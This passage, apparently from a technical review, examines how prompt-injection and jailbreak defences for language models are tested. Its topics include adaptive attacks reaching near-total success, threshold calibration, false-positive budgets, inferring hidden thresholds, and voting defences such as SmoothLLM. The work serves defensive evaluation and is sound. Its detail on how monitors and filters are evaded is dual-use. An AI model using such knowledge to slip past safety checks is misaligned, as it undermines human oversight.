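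The attack success rate (ASR) was above 90% for most of the defences, although most of their designers had reported rates near zero. The rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% on a static benchmark to 96% in the retest. The learning attacker reached 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and beat StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case tested. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes an earlier, independent retest of Circuit Breakers that also reached 100%. The attacker in that retest could manipulate the model's internal representation of the text, and made only three changes to an attack the designers had already tried.

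The other seven defences were all tested against the evolutionary search on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office tasks and encounters planted instructions. The table shows the results for two underlying models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 Mini. "Utility" measures how well the agent does the user's tasks.

| Defence | Utility, Gemini | Static ASR, Gemini | Search ASR, Gemini | Search ASR, GPT-5 Mini |
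|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

With Gemini, the search succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the four filters and 71% of the time against PIGuard. After each try, the search received the filter's verdict and suspicion score, which is generous access because an operator can hide both. But participants in the competition also got past Protect AI's filter and PromptGuard without seeing any scores.

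PIGuard got a better result but reduced utility from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt whether the small robustness that some filters showed would survive at an acceptable FPR. They report one result for each filter and model, which isn't enough to tell. Protect AI's filter reduced utility just as much as PIGuard but stopped far fewer attacks, so losing utility doesn't guarantee security.

The results for GPT-5 Mini show how static tests can mislead. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against that model, even when it had no defence, so a designer using that test could have reported a perfect score for a defence that did nothing. The search reached a 75% success rate against the undefended model, and compared with that baseline, Spotlighting, PIGuard and Model Armor do seem to help. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would produce high success rates here too, but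 they didn't test this.

The "above 90%" figure therefore depends on the underlying model as well as the defence. The drop from the undefended rate is a fairer measure. On Gemini, PIGuard reduced the rate by 29 percentage points, and the other six defences reduced it by between 1 and 11 points.

### People against automated search

On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the human participants as a group succeeded on 100% and the search on 69%. The comparison favours the people because hundreds of them took part and a scenario counted as broken if anyone succeeded, whereas the search ran once per scenario. Three people each attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. People still seem to find attacks that the search misses, but much of the gap probably comes from the number of people who took part.

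Success rates per submission are even harder to interpret. On one task, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 23.8% succeeded when PromptGuard was protecting it. The rate was probably higher with PromptGuard because different people were submitting, or because the same people had become better at attacking. PromptGuard can only block text, so it is unlikely to have made attacks easier.

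Nasr and colleagues warn that their results aren't comparable across defences. They tested each defence the way its original paper did, so the benchmarks and attacks differ. For example, RPO's 98% is for jailbreaks and MetaSecAlign's 96% is for prompt injections, so the figures don't show that MetaSecAlign is stronger.

Nasr and colleagues also left out "plan-then-execute" defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text, so a planted instruction can't add an action. The attacks would have been bound to fail against these defences in most of the chosen scenarios. Nasr and colleagues note that such designs suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce utility. Still, the twelve defences that failed all depend on a model to recognise or resist an attack, so their failures provide little evidence about systems that restrict what the agent can do.

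### What the original tests had in common

The most common fault in tests of language-model defences was using a static set of attacks, usually prompts that had worked on older models. Such sets are small and public, and several designers had also used known attacks to build their defences, which made a good score likely.

Other designers did run an automated search, but they applied a published algorithm unchanged, much as the designers in 2020 had reused attacks built for earlier defences. Search budgets were also often small. In an extreme case from 2018, designers tested a randomised image classifier with a single-step attack, and the retesters reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero.

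Data Sentinel failed on retesting even though its designers had avoided these faults. They had trained it with adaptive attacks in mind, tested it against some, and reported that it missed almost nothing. The 2020 retest found the same problem on a larger scale. Once one adaptive attack fails, a defence's designer has less reason than anyone else to look for another.

### Retests in 2026

More recent results are similar, though the gaps are often smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which proposes its own defence, compared the best static attack with the best adaptive attack on a range of existing defences. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign,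 the defences that looked strongest in the static test.

These rates are well below those Nasr and colleagues reported, perhaps because the attacks were weaker. The small model may also have been less able to do what the attacker wanted. In another 2026 test on a small model, the agent could carry out only three of the six attacker goals in one set of tasks, even when asked directly.

Static tests can also rank defences in the wrong order, which could lead a developer to install the weaker one. On one of the models that Bayoumi and colleagues used in November 2026, one of two defences was stronger against static attacks, but the other was stronger against adaptive attacks.

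A few defences have held up. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker spent up to 500 rounds trying to make chatbots disclose protected information. Every defence that relied on a model eventually failed. The strongest lasted between 247 and 277 rounds, so they would have passed a test that stopped at 200. A filter on the chatbot's output prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, protected information is well defined, which makes it easier to filter than harmful content.

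Progent, a defence for software agents, also did well. It uses ordinary code to check each action against a list of what the agent may do, although a language model writes and updates the list. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AgentDojo with a small open model as the agent. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An adaptive attack aimed at the model that writes the list succeeded 2.6% of the time.

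An adaptive attacker can also use the standard attack, so the 2.6% figure understates the ASR. The adaptive attack did better than the standard one on banking tasks (3.7% against 1.9%) but worse on workplace messaging (4.2% against 10.8%). Taking the better attack for each group of tasks gives an average of 4.8%. That average includes a third group on which no attack succeeded, even without a defence. On the other two groups, Progent cut the ASR from about 39% to about 7%.

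This is still a large reduction, and it fits what Progent's designers found in their own adaptive tests on a stronger model. But the retest used one handwritten attack, and Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its wording may have made the agent less likely to obey. They work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle. Progent also cut the agent's utility under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

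*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar success from its designers' own tests. No adaptive attacker could make the system authorise an action, even with full inside knowledge, but the test covered only 30 scenarios with a budget of ten. There is good reason to expect such systems to do better, because they restrict actions by fixed rules and an attacker has to do more than fool a model. However, none of them has yet faced a broad independent retest like the one in 2025. Narisetty and colleagues point out that confidence in filters was just as high before adaptive attacks broke them.

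Some designers have become more careful about what they claim. *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to ignore planted instructions, tried an adaptive attack that learns from its own successes. The attack got no useful feedback, so it never improved. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness. It limits its claim to static attacks and leaves the adaptive case open.

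## How does the detection threshold change the result?

Testers usually report a detector's results at one threshold, but a different threshold can change those results greatly. *Passing the Test You Trained On* ran PIGuard, one of the filters that Nasr and colleagues retested, on texts from AgentDojo. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught almost three-quarters of the planted instructions and flagged a fifth of the harmless texts. At a threshold that flagged only 1% of the harmless texts, it caught 2.1% of the planted instructions.

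### The trade-off at every threshold

A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots a detector's TPR against its FPR at every threshold. With the threshold above every score, the detector flags nothing and both rates are zero. As the threshold falls, both rates rise, until the detector flags everything and both reach 100%. Changing the threshold only moves the detector to another point on the same curve, so the developer needs a better detector to catch more attacks at the same FPR.

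The usual summary is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5, and a detector that ranks every attack above every harmless input gets 1.

AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors. But it is a poor guide to how well one will work in use, because it gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%. Nobody would run a chatbot that refused 60% of harmless requests, yet AUROC counts a detector's performance at that rate as much as its performance around 1%.

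Comparing detectors at their default thresholds is misleading, because a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing on every detector. *Passing the Test You Trained On* ran fifteen detectors at 0.5 on harmless tool outputs, and their false positive rates ranged from zero to 93.1%. PIGuard gave the message "Password updated." a score of 1.00, so no practical threshold would let it through.

### Setting a budget for false alarms

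The standard rule is to decide first how many false alarms the service can tolerate. Let α be that FPR budget, C a set of harmless inputs used for calibration, and s(x) the score of input x. The threshold is

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of { s(x) : x in C },

and the detector flags any input that scores above τ. With 1,000 harmless inputs and a budget of 1%, τ is the score that ten of them exceed. The rule uses no attacks. The tester runs those afterwards and reports the TPR at the chosen FPR, often written "TPR@1% FPR".

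A small calibration set makes the threshold unreliable. With 200 inputs and an FPR limit of 1%, the threshold depends on the two or three highest scores. Even if real traffic comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, about one such threshold in twenty will have a true FPR above 3%. With 1,000 inputs, about one in twenty will have a true FPR above 1.7%.

Some developers weigh false alarms against missed attacks instead of setting a fixed limit on one of them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that use Gemini's internal state to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. The team chose each threshold to minimise a weighted sum of error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms from ordinary traffic. The weights matter in this field because many harmful requests look like legitimate security work. This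 rule suits developers who can say how much each error matters, but readers need to know the weights to interpret the result.

### When attacks are rare

A 1% FPR may be too lenient when nearly all traffic is harmless. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a 1% FPR and a 90% TPR. It catches 90 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms (1% of 999,900), so only about one flag in 112 is an attack.

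If π is the share of requests that are attacks, the share of flags that are correct is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

The table applies this to the same million requests. The lower two TPRs are invented, to show what stricter thresholds might cost.

| FPR | TPR | False alarms | Attacks caught | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 1,000 | 70 | 6.5% |
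| 0.01% | 40% | 100 | 40 | 29% |

A balanced test set hides this problem. On 500 attacks and 500 harmless requests, the detector in the first row would raise 450 correct flags and 5 false ones, so 99% of its flags would be correct. FPR and TPR are the same in both settings, so the difference comes only from the mix of traffic.

Computer security has had this problem for decades. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of the rules that security teams use to detect intruders, traces the argument to Axelsson, who showed that even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when intrusions are rare enough. It also cites measurements from a security operations centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them were true attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 27% were attempts that failed. Nearly half were correct matches on activity that had a business reason,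 so a more accurate matching rule wouldn't have removed them.

The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens to flagged requests. Blocking 9,999 harmless requests is a serious failure, but sending them to a second, more careful check may do little harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's jailbreak filters, which run a compute-heavy classifier only on content flagged by one that needs less compute. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their system passes requests that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to the model gave a lower error rate than using either the detector or the model alone, though the margins of error were wide.

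The second check may also be a person, in which case the auditor has to decide what counts as a flag. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audits a defence for a common standard that connects models to outside tools. The defence can deny a request or refer it to a human reviewer. Depending on how the auditor converted those outcomes into verdicts, the same run had an FPR of 11.70% and a TPR of 94.77%, or an FPR of 1.51% and a TPR of 0.80%. A buyer could not tell from either pair of rates that 68.5% of all traffic in that run went to a reviewer.

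### Thresholds that don't transfer

The budget rule guarantees a low FPR only on traffic like the calibration set. *Beyond AUROC*, published in November 2026, tested what happens on other traffic. It covered four detectors that read a language model's internal workings:

- MTK compares the model's internal representation of a prompt, layer by layer, with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts.
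- GradSafe compares gradients, the calculations that show how the model would have to change to comply with the prompt.
- HiddenDetect looks for internal signs that the model is about to refuse.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state.

A fifth detector, included as a baseline, measures only how improbable the text is. The researchers tested all five on four small chat models from 2023 and 2024, using twelve families of published jailbreaks.

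Each threshold was first set for a 5% false positive rate (FPR) using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, MTK's FPR was 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model. The linear probe, GradSafe and the baseline also exceeded 5% on all four models, and HiddenDetect did on three. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%.

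Some of the high FPRs could be due to chance, because there were only 200 calibration prompts. But chance would rarely push the FPR above about 9%, and most of the combinations on ToxicChat exceeded that. MTK's FPR was also lower when the researchers calibrated it on an equally small sample of real prompts, so sample size wasn't the main problem. Part of the cause was that the reference data for MTK and the linear probe included Dolly prompts. Both therefore gave other Dolly prompts unusually low scores, so the rule set the threshold unusually low.

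The low threshold also made the detectors look better at catching attacks. The next table shows the results on Llama-2, one of the four models, with the threshold set first on Dolly and then on about 1,000 real prompts from ToxicChat. Both FPRs come from a separate set of 500 ToxicChat prompts, and the TPRs are averages over the twelve attack families.

| Detector | FPR, Dolly threshold | TPR, Dolly threshold | FPR, ToxicChat threshold | TPR, ToxicChat threshold |
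|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| Improbable text (baseline) | 16.2% | 34.3% | 6.0% | 25.2% |

A designer who calibrated and tested MTK on Dolly could accurately report that it caught 96.5% of attacks at a false positive rate of about 5%. But an operator who installed it would see nearly a quarter of harmless prompts flagged. Raising the threshold to fix that would reduce the share of attacks caught to 57.0%.

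*Passing the Test You Trained On* found the same problem in detectors for software agents. One of them, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs on one agent benchmark and 66.9% on another. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a tag stating where a text came from, and on one benchmark the correct tag reduced its false positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. Detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other, so an operator can learn a lot about a detector by running it on harmless outputs from a similar agent.

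Attacks can also change after a threshold is set. *Confidently Wrong* set thresholds for three detectors at a 1% FPR on a standard collection of direct attacks and harmless prompts, then kept those thresholds for other kinds of traffic. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. The missed attacks had an average score of 0.01 or less in every case, so at most about a tenth of them can have scored above 0.1. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 would have caught almost none of them. Catching most of them would have required a threshold close to zero, which is possible only if harmless inputs score even lower.

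These detectors can still do well on pooled calibration error, a common check of whether scores are accurate probabilities. It compares the scores with the actual share of attacks among all inputs. On a set of 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, one detector had a pooled error of only 0.06, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.91. Attacks made up 7% of the set, so even scoring every attack as certainly harmless could have added only about 0.07 to the pooled error. In real traffic, where attacks are much rarer, it would add almost nothing.

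An operator can monitor traffic and recalibrate when it changes. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested this with four safety classifiers. The monitor raised an alarm after 91.5% of the changes and in 5.6% of matched streams with no change, so it has its own operating point, which trades missed changes against false alarms.

Recalibrating on live traffic also requires someone to remove the attacks first. If attacks made up 2% of the sample and had the highest scores, a threshold that flagged 1% of the sample would let half of the attacks through.

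### High AUROC, few detections

The twelve-family averages in *Beyond AUROC* conceal much larger failures on individual attack families. One family is suffix attacks, which add optimised text to the end of a forbidden request. At the threshold calibrated on real prompts, MTK missed nearly nine in ten of these attacks on Llama-2 (TPR 0.114), although most readers would consider its AUROC of 0.942 good. On Llama-3, its TPR was 0.002 and its AUROC was 0.918.

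Both figures can be right because AUROC ignores where the threshold falls. If every attack in a family gets exactly the same score and 5.8% of harmless prompts score higher, a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt 94.2% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.942. But a threshold with a 5% FPR is just above the attacks' score and catches none of them, while one with a 6% FPR is just below it and catches them all.

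MTK on Llama-2 came close to this extreme. As the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, its TPR for suffix attacks rose from 0.114 to 1.000. On the 500 harmless test prompts, that meant 11 more false alarms, from 27 to 38, while MTK went from missing most suffix attacks to catching all of them. A single TPR from that part of the curve is not very informative, and the researchers recommend reporting each attack family separately.

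The published suffix attacks all used the same request, which could explain why their scores bunched together. The researchers therefore built a set of 850 attacks with different requests. MTK still caught only 11.2% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. With the suffixes removed, it caught 93.5% and 96.9% of the same requests.

At a nominal FPR of 5%, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a TPR below 20%. Without suffix attacks, 9 still did, usually because of requests translated into Zulu.

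At a 1% FPR, the highest average TPR for any internal detector on any model was 0.416, on Llama-3. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| Improbable text (baseline) | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% |

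MTK has the highest AUROC and the highest TPR at 5% FPR, but at 1% FPR the linear probe's TPR is more than twice as high as MTK's. At 1%, MTK barely beats the crude baseline, whose AUROC is not far above chance. Yet that baseline catches every suffix attack on three of the four models, even at 1%, because optimised suffixes make the text improbable. The researchers warn against treating their figures as a ranking, since they had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect to some of the models. The figures still show that a ranking at one FPR may not hold at another.

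The choice of reference prompts mattered as much as MTK's threshold. On the Mistral model, redrawing the reference prompts at random moved MTK's TPR for suffix attacks anywhere between 0 and 100% with the same test prompts. The researchers then replaced 200 of the malicious references with examples resembling suffix attacks and recalibrated the threshold. On Llama-3, the TPR for suffix attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5% and didn't help with suffix attacks.

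MTK's released code uses one random seed per model, which fixes the reference prompts and other random choices. The researchers compared those seeds with about 50 alternatives, and the released seeds ranked first by average AUROC for three models and second for the fourth. The researchers don't speculate about why, but a user who draws new reference prompts should expect slightly worse results than the published ones.

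All of these attacks were static, so the TPRs are closer to a best case than a worst case. The TPRs also measure the share of attack prompts caught rather than how much harm was prevented. When the researchers checked 40 responses that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only 3 contained help that someone could act on.

### Choosing the threshold after seeing the attacks

A tester who looks at the attack scores before setting the threshold can make almost any detector look better. For MTK, a threshold with an FPR of 7.6% would let the tester report that the detector caught every suffix attack on Llama-2. That would be true for those 500 prompts, but attacks with slightly lower scores, which an adaptive attacker looks for, would get through.

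Using the harmless half of the test set to choose the threshold is a milder form of the same mistake. *Passing the Test You Trained On* does this for its 1% figures and acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because an operator has to choose the threshold in advance.

The remedy is to choose the threshold on separate data and freeze it before the test. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for a defence against attackers who split a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces and send them separately. TwinGate compares each new request with all earlier requests to the service, from any sender. It uses one threshold to decide whether the new request is close enough to an earlier one to inherit its verdict, and another to decide whether it seems to share a hidden goal with an earlier request, in which case TwinGate blocks it.

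Sun and colleagues divided their data into training, validation and test sets, keeping all the pieces of each goal in the same set. They tried combinations of the two thresholds on the validation set and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within a strict limit on the false positive rate. With both thresholds then fixed, TwinGate caught more than 76% of attack goals in the test set, with a false positive rate below 0.2%.

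The two rates use different units, however. A goal counts as caught if TwinGate blocks at least one of its pieces, while the FPR is per request. In one experiment, the first block came at piece 2.65 on average, so the attacker would usually have one or two answers by then. At the 1,700 requests per second that TwinGate can handle, even a 0.2% FPR would mean up to three or four wrongful blocks every second.

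Freezing the thresholds also doesn't make the test data realistic. Sun and colleagues drew the harmless requests for validation and testing from the same collections, and removed any that another safety classifier had flagged. This removed mislabelled attacks, but probably also harmless requests that look suspicious, which are the most likely to cause false alarms. The FPR on real traffic could well be higher. Kramár and colleagues set a harder test for their Gemini detectors by drawing the validation and test data from different distributions.

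TwinGate's designers also attacked the system with full access to its weights. Their best attack succeeded 18% of the time, compared with about 99% against the undefended model.

### Leaving out the false-positive rate

Like a TPR, an ASR or even a certificate for a detector's verdict should be reported with an FPR. Retraining changes the detector's scores, which moves the operating point even at a fixed threshold, so it can hide a rise in false alarms.

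*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents that browse websites for a user. The attack pages showed pop-ups that looked like ordinary notices but led to something harmful. The benchmark counted an agent as compromised if it typed into a fake sign-in form, granted a permission or requested a file before the defence raised an alarm.

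WARD, a detector built for such agents, barely helped against these pages. Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD's larger version on the pages. They measured false alarms on copies of the pop-ups with a legitimate notice and no harmful link.

| Agent | Compromises, original | Compromises, retrained | False alarms, original | False alarms, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only screenshots | 91.5% | 0% | 1.1% | 38.9% |
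| Also reads page elements | 87.0% | 0% | 1.1% | 76.7% |

The retrained detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. Its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups from a different benchmark rose from zero to more than 40%, although the detector would look perfect if we had only the compromise columns.

The 0% is also less impressive than it looks, because the detector had trained on the benchmark's own attack pages, which weren't adapted to the retrained version. The comparison doesn't show that retraining was better than lowering the threshold. A tester could check this by lowering the original detector's threshold until it also flagged 38.9% of the harmless pop-ups, and then counting the compromises.

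Harmless copies of attack pop-ups are about the hardest inputs the retrained detector could face, so its FPR across everyday browsing would probably be lower. DeAction, another defence in the benchmark, checks each action against the user's task. It reduced the compromise rate of the agent that reads page elements from 89.3% to 70.4%, but it raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs even on easy pages with nothing more suspicious than a cookie banner.

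### Keeping the threshold secret

A test can also make a defence look stronger than it is by withholding the threshold from the attacker. A threshold is easy to infer, though it may seem a good secret under Kerckhoffs's principle because an operator can change it in seconds. An attacker who can calculate scores and see verdicts needs only about ten well-chosen submissions to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within a thousandth, since each verdict can halve the range of possible values. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold can also aim for the lowest possible score.

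*Revisiting JBShield* shows how much an attacker's knowledge can change the result. JBShield flags a prompt only if two scores, one for harmful content and one for signs of a jailbreak, both exceed their thresholds. Its designers reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings on Llama-3. In the paper's retest, attacks that ignored the detector succeeded 1% to 6% of the time. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector, including both thresholds, succeeded 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% in the strongest configuration.

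That attacker knew much more than the thresholds, so the retest doesn't show how much knowing the thresholds alone would help. The attack still worked after the retesters recalibrated JBShield with 10 to 50 prompts of each type, which suggests that replacing the thresholds wouldn't have stopped it.

They also proposed their own detector and gave the attacker its threshold from the start. Their best attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. Other researchers may find a stronger attack, but a hidden threshold can't explain the low success rate.

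## How does the number of detection iterations change the result?

Some detectors check each input several times and combine the verdicts. Extra checks can raise or lower both the TPR and the FPR, depending on the combination rule. Changing the number of checks therefore moves the operating point even if the threshold stays the same.

### Combining the verdicts

Suppose a detector makes n passes over an input and flags it on each pass with probability p, independently of the other passes. For attacks, p is the single-pass TPR, and for harmless inputs it is the single-pass FPR. The probability that the defence blocks the input is

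- 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ if any flag blocks,
- pⁿ if all n passes must flag, and
- the sum of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ for j from k to n, if at least k passes must flag.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j passes out of n. The table gives the results for five passes of a detector with a single-pass TPR of 80% and FPR of 2%.

| Rule | TPR | FPR | False alarms per million harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
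| One pass only | 80% | 2% | 20,000 |
| Any flag blocks | 99.97% | 9.6% | 96,000 |
| Two of five | 99.3% | 0.38% | 3,800 |
| Three of five | 94.2% | 0.008% | 78 |
| All five must flag | 32.8% | almost zero | fewer than 1 |

Under the any-flag rule, an attack gets through only if all five passes miss it, which happens 0.032% of the time (0.2⁵). But a harmless input has five chances to set off a false alarm. Requiring all five passes to flag an input reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through, because a single miss is enough.

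The two-of-five and three-of-five rules do better than the single pass on both rates. If the passes are independent, the only drawback is the extra computing time.

### Comparing at equal FPR

The all-must-flag rule has very poor results in the table, but its FPR is also millions of times lower than that of a single pass. A fair comparison sets each rule's threshold separately so that all the rules have the same combined FPR.

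For a combined FPR of 2%, the any-flag rule needs a single-pass FPR of 0.40%, since 1 − (1 − 0.0040)⁵ is about 0.02. The all-must-flag rule can use a much lower threshold, with a single-pass FPR of 45.7%. The change in TPR depends on the detector's ROC curve. The next table assumes that harmless inputs and attacks have bell-shaped score distributions of equal width, spaced so that a single pass still has a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 2%.

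| Rule | Single-pass FPR | Single-pass TPR | Combined FPR | Combined TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass only | 2% | 80% | 2% | 80% |
| Any flag blocks | 0.40% | 59.7% | 2% | 98.9% |
| Three of five | 13.5% | 96.4% | 2% | 99.95% |
| All five must flag | 45.7% | 99.7% | 2% | 98.7% |

The all-must-flag rule now catches 98.7% of attacks instead of 32.8%, almost the same share as the any-flag rule. Most of the earlier gap in detection came from the two rules' different false positive rates.

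For each n, testers should therefore set the threshold so that the complete n-pass detector meets the same FPR budget, and only then compare TPRs or ASRs. Calculating the combined FPR from the formula is riskier, because the formula assumes that errors on harmless inputs are independent.

### When every pass makes the same mistake

Repeating the check can affect two detectors with the same TPR of 80% very differently. If a detector flags each attack on 80% of passes, repetition helps a lot. If it flags the same 80% of attacks on every pass, repetition doesn't help at all, because its misses are fully correlated across passes.

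Here is the first example again, at the original threshold, with fully correlated misses. Errors on harmless inputs are still independent.

| Rule, five passes | TPR, independent misses | TPR, fully correlated misses | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag blocks | 99.97% | 80% | 9.6% |
| Three of five | 94.2% | 80% | 0.008% |
| All five must flag | 32.8% | 80% | almost zero |

The any-flag rule now catches no more attacks than a single pass but raises nearly five times as many false alarms. The all-must-flag rule is now the best of the three. If errors on harmless inputs are fully correlated too, every rule gives a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 2%, so four of the five passes add nothing. This always happens with a detector that returns the same score whenever it is given the same text.

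Most real detectors fall somewhere in between. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the average of N votes, each correct with probability p, as

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two votes. With independent votes (ρ = 0), the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. With correlated votes it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, however many there are. The formula also implies that N correlated votes are worth about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones.

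*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how correlated the errors of nine language models were when they labelled the same 1,000 items. The average correlation was 0.391, which made the nine votes equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent votes.

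Those were nine different models, and nobody was trying to fool them. Repeated passes by one model over the same text could easily be more correlated. An attacker makes this worse by searching for inputs that every pass misses. In the example with fully correlated misses, an attacker who can find the 20% of attacks that the detector never flags will succeed every time, however many passes the detector makes.

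Voting can help an attacker even if individual checks sometimes flag the prompt. The defence by Armstrong and colleagues makes 25 checks and blocks a prompt if at least nine of them, or 36%, flag it. If the checks are independent and each has a 50% chance of flagging the prompt, the vote blocks it 94.6% of the time. If each has a 20% chance, the prompt would get past a single check 80% of the time but past the vote about 95% of the time. Voting makes the outcome more certain when the chance per check is well above or well below 36%, so an attacker who gets it well below 36% benefits from the extra checks.

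An any-flag rule with 25 checks would block that second prompt 99.6% of the time. But to keep the combined FPR at 2%, each check would need an FPR below 0.1%. That stricter threshold would make each check less likely to flag the attack.

### Voting over altered copies

One way to make the passes differ is to alter the input each time. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) made N copies of each prompt, changed a small percentage of the characters in each at random and ran the model on every copy. If most of the responses were jailbroken, the defence returned one of those, and otherwise it returned a safe one. The method relies on the fact that attack suffixes found by automated search often stop working when a few characters change.

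If each altered copy has a probability α of defeating the attack, the k-of-n formula gives the probability that the vote defeats it. To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assumed that an attack fails if at least a certain number of its characters change and works otherwise. Real attacks may not have such a sharp cutoff, so *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic certificate for SmoothLLM instead.

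A tie counts as a win for the defence, so its success rate rises and falls as N increases. With two copies, one safe response is enough, so the rule is effectively "any flag blocks". With three copies, the defence needs two safe responses. If α is 70%, the defence succeeds 70% of the time with one copy, 91% with two, 78% with three and 92% with four. Robey and colleagues tested only even numbers of copies (2, 4, 6, 8 and 10), so their results don't show the drops at odd numbers.

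Robey and colleagues found that SmoothLLM greatly reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on two models from 2023. With two copies of the prompt and 10% of the characters swapped for random ones, the ASR fell from 98.0% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52.0% to 3.1% on Llama 2. With more than six copies, it fell below 1% on both. However, the attacker had prepared the adversarial suffixes against the undefended model. Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on a simplified stand-in for SmoothLLM, and it did no better than the static attack. That is weak evidence of robustness, because random defences can disrupt an attack's search without removing the inputs that work.

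Altering characters also does little to stop an attack that depends on the meaning of the whole prompt, since every copy keeps that meaning. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) found only moderate robustness to such attacks and proposed rewording the prompt without changing what it asks.

SmoothLLM multiplies the computation for each prompt by N, the number of copies, and makes ordinary answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker still needs far more computation than the defender, because the search takes about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix while the defence typically takes at most 20 per prompt. But the defence also has to process harmless prompts, so with ten copies, a service that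 receives a million prompts has to run the model nine million extra times.

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the responses to all the altered copies of an input and flags the input if any two differ by more than a threshold, or if every response is a refusal. This rule is stricter than SmoothLLM's majority vote because one response that differs enough from the others is sufficient to flag the input. In one of the paper's examples, only one of SmoothLLM's eight copies stopped the attack, so the majority vote let it through.

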